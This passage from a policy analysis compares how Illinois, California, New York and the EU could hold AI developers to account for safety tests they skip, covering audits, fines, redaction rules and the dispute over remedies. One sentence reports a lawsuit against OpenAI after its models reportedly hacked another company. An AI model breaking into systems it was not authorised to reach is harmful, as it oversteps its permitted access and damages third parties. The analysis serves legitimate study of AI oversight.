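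The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Illinois Act, which requires developers to follow the framework, publish transparency reports and avoid misleading statements. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what it published. The auditor's report must describe any "material deviations" from section 10 and explain the rationale for each. It must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe how the auditor carried out the audit and what information it reviewed.

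An auditor would check test coverage where the developer made commitments about it in its framework. If the developer promised an uplift study before every release and skipped one, the auditor should report the omission and the developer's reason for it. This audit requirement is the closest provision in the American laws to a duty to report omissions.

The auditor's job would be harder if the framework promised only "appropriate evaluations". An auditor could ask whether finishing seven of ten planned tests was appropriate, but the Act doesn't define a sufficient set of tests, and auditors are usually reluctant to fail a client on a question of judgement. The assessment of internal controls might help more, because an auditor could reasonably criticise a company that kept no record of which planned tests its staff had finished, whatever the framework promised.

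The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids either from having a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. A lenient auditor could decide that stopping a hacking test after 100 runs was too minor to count as "material", and not mention it.

The state may not see everything the auditor wrote. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It keeps the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. If the developer cited public safety to redact a passage about a skipped biology test, officials would know only that it had removed something and, in general terms, why.

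Illinois developers don't have to publish and follow a framework under this law until 2028, so skipping the uplift study in March 2027 would not breach that duty. The public might wait most of a year for the audit of a model released in early 2028, and by then the developer could have replaced the model several times.

### What a skipped test could cost

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers that ignore information requests or deny access to a model, although Lawfare puts the limit for those failures at 1%.

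California's fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's new office can separately charge developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the same maximum penalties as New York and made it a violation not to hire an auditor.

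California and New York had both planned larger fines for developers. California's maximum was $10 million before lawmakers reduced it, and New York's planned maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The table compares the limits with the revenue of two hypothetical developers, one that only just counts as large and one that earns $20 billion a year.

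| Maximum fine for one violation | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, first violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU: €15 million or 3% of turnover | About 3% | 3% |

The larger company takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for it would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. Lawfare put the EU maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

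A state fine could therefore be worth paying. Suppose the $20 billion company can release its model a week earlier by dropping the uplift study, and the new model raises that week's revenue by 1%. The company would gain almost $4 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. If a court treated three promised but skipped tests as three violations, the maximum fine would rise to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, but neither law specifies whether they would count as one violation or three.

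A ruling that a company broke a safety law might worry its customers, investors and insurers more than the fine. California's attorney general can also seek an injunction under other state laws, as he has against OpenAI.

The Commission can order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could recall a model "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall would be disproportionate for one missing study, so the Commission would more likely tell the developer to run the study, or accept a promise to do so, which Article 93 allows it to make legally binding. It could use the same procedure to get a developer to promise to provide a list of dropped tests with each future Model Report.

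The EU's large maximum fine may also be a poor guide to what a developer would pay. Lawfare found that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, led to a fine in the first year. The Commission is under political pressure as well. According to Soares, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law.

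Congress could change the American penalties. Mills reported that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a developer would reach California's maximum penalty in four days. The leading pending federal bills on frontier AI would leave stronger state rules in place, and they seem to focus more on government evaluation of models than on making developers list the tests they skipped. Federal lawsuits may be a more immediate threat to the state laws. Davis Polk notes that a December 2025 executive order raised the possibility of such lawsuits against "the most onerous and excessive" of them.

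### The dispute over remedies

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It argues that if lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 deals with this by trusting companies to design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and letting government bodies verify it. The same reasoning is a strong argument against writing a fixed list of tests into law, since a list from 2024 would have been full of benchmarks on which today's models score near the maximum.

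SB 53 is weak on verification, because it lets officials read what developers send them but provides no audits and no right to test a model. Ziosi and colleagues seem to accept part of this criticism, since they write that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question. It may be the most important one for skipped tests, because each specific promise gives officials something to check. The state is at least gaining some expertise, as Michael Chen, one of the report's authors, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, though another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic.

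Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that transparency is not enough. It says that without systematic compliance checks, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and may reach only "fairly egregious cases". Events so far fit this prediction fairly well. California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its models hacked another company, but the complaints about missing risk assessments have led to no public action.

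The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could lawfully announce that it does almost nothing to assess these risks. It wants independent verification and an agency that can set and revise standards. The two have to go together, because without standards an auditor could only hold a company to what it wrote, which would reward the developers that promised least. But standards bring back the dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, and an agency may not be able to revise them as fast as the models change.

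Some of the group's argument is out of date. It praised New York's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards, but the final version no longer requires them, and it wrote before Illinois adopted audits. The group was also judging SB 53 as a model for federal law. A federal rule needs to be more adaptable because Congress might take years to correct it, while California can amend its law every session.

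Other critics think more reporting would do harm. Their objections apply especially strongly to a mandatory list of the tests a developer didn't run.

Business groups have complained about SB 53's penalties for paperwork errors, and their complaint would be stronger against a rule that required developers to report every skipped test. A large developer may start thousands of automated tests while it trains a model, and many will crash or become pointless. If the law counted each of these as an omission, staff would spend their time explaining trivial failures, and the important omissions would be hard to find. A rule covering only the tests in the plan that managers approved before release would avoid most of this. In the ten-test case, the developer would have to write only three short explanations. Developers could respond by approving shorter plans, so a regulator would also need to compare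 the plans of similar companies.

An attacker could learn where to start from a public note that nobody had tested whether a model would help with a particular toxin. Developers could still give regulators such entries in confidence, as they do with other documents. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read material on company premises without taking notes, which should satisfy almost every company's concerns about secrecy.

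**Box-ticking.** Lawfare warned that the EU could end up with paperwork that satisfies the law without producing useful safety information. A developer that had to list missing tests might run a weak version of each one, such as an uplift study with six volunteers, and mark it as complete. Requiring developers to report planned and completed sample sizes would expose the hacking test but not a study that was weak from the start. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a list of tests can't show whether they were any good. Still, a regulator has to know that a test took place before it can ask how the developer ran it.

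Nobody prominent seems to be campaigning for such a list. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for audits and standards, and the main recommendations in *Trust but Verify* concern evaluation capacity, incident reporting and the risks of AI that automates its own development. The expert body Gallagher proposes could supply the baseline for a list, but not the list itself. New York's office could probably require a list soonest, using its rulemaking power.
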